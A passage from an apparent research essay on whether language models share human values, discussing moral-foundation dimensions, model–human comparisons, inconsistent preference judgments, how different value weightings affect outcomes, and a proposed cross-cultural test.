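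The near-perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the sensible answers to most dilemmas reflect the same few values, any two sensible respondents will have similar profiles, even if they disagree on the dilemmas that divide people.

### How far people differ

The models in *Knowing But Not Doing* also agreed closely with people. The correlation was 0.91 for the questionnaire and 0.99 for the dilemmas, but these figures compare averages. Suppose one person rates freedom 8 and security 2, and another does the reverse. Both values average 5, so a model that rates each at 5 matches the average exactly but doesn't match either person. To decide whether models share human values, we would need to compare how much a model differs from a person with how much two people differ from each other.

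*Utility Engineering* made this kind of comparison for politics, calculating preferences over 150 policies for a range of models and for more than 30 American politicians and parties. The models formed a tight cluster, while the politicians were spread from left to right. By this measure, models differ from each other much less than people do. However, a language model simulated the politicians' preferences, and its simulations may exaggerate partisan differences.

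People also draw the boundaries of value-laden concepts differently. After a divorce and an annulment, a Catholic priest might say a couple were never married, while their neighbours would say they were. The priest and the neighbours both understand marriage, but they give different weight to religion, law and custom.

Language models' judgments about one person's values can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how much a described person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, then $10 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' judgments were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The concept of a person's values that we can extract by asking these models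 is therefore not a stable set of weights. Real people's choices are often inconsistent too, so a faithful model might not produce stable weights either.

### Shared dimensions and different weights

Much of this evidence would fit if minds that know about people shared the dimensions of value, such as care, liberty and loyalty, but differed in how they weighted each one and where they drew its boundaries. All the models that Yu and colleagues examined distinguished the five foundations, while post-training changed how strongly each foundation registered. The politically loaded features exclusive to Qwen and Llama may also reflect different weights on subjects that both models represent. One commenter on the natural abstraction hypothesis compared this to a menu, where the world might determine which norms are available but not which ones a mind chooses.

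Davidad and Alfour gave an example of partial overlap when they discussed genetic selection of embryos. Both cared whether anyone was coerced and what would happen to the range of human genes. Davidad wanted sharp lines on both. Alfour thought coercion mattered more, and that the line on genetic diversity depended almost entirely on how one chose to measure it.

We might expect this pattern because harm and disloyalty can occur separately and have different effects, so anyone who predicts human affairs benefits from distinguishing them. But nothing outside people's minds determines how much harm is as bad as one betrayal. How a group weighs the two is a fact about that group, and a system that models the group can learn this fact without adopting the same weighting.

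The effect of a difference in weights depends on the choices available. Suppose a person gives care a weight of 0.7 and liberty 0.3, and an AI system has the weights reversed. If options' scores for care and liberty vary independently and follow the same bell curve, the two will agree about which of two random options is better 76% of the time. Suppose instead that the system divides a fixed budget between care and liberty. If each extra unit of care means one less unit of liberty, the system will spend everything on liberty, and the person will get 43% of the value that the best division would have given them. If returns diminish, so that the possible combinations form a quarter circle, the person will get 72%.

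These losses are serious but limited, because both parties give both dimensions some weight. A missing dimension is worse, because a system that gave privacy no weight would sacrifice all of it for the slightest gain in anything else. The boundaries of a concept can matter as much. Two systems could give the same weight to the suffering of persons but disagree completely about how to treat an animal, a foetus or a digital mind if only one of them counted it as a person.

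The idea can also become trivial if the shared dimensions are too general. As one critic observed, everyone who divides the world into "good" and "bad" will agree that it should be made good, but this agreement is worthless if they disagree about which situations are good. The dimensions have to be specific enough that people and models apply them to the same cases. The two "care" directions in one OLMo model differ, which leaves some doubt about whether researchers have found such dimensions.

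Reblitz-Richardson's work on dilemmas raises another doubt. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson found the direction that separates stories in which the two conflict from neutral text. If models represented such a conflict as just a combination of its two foundations, the directions for those foundations should account for most of the dilemma's direction. They accounted for about 12%, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Some of the rest is probably style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were not. But a conflict between values may also involve considerations that the separate foundations leave out, in which case a list of weights would not fully describe anyone's values.

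A better test would collect choices in many dilemmas from people in several cultures and from models with different training data. Researchers could then fit two kinds of description to these choices, one that uses the same dimensions for every person and model and varies only the weights, and one that also varies the dimensions. If the simpler description predicted new choices equally well, there would be good evidence that the dimensions of value are part of the shared core, and people would only need to specify the weights. If it worked for people but failed for models, the models would be missing something that people have in common.
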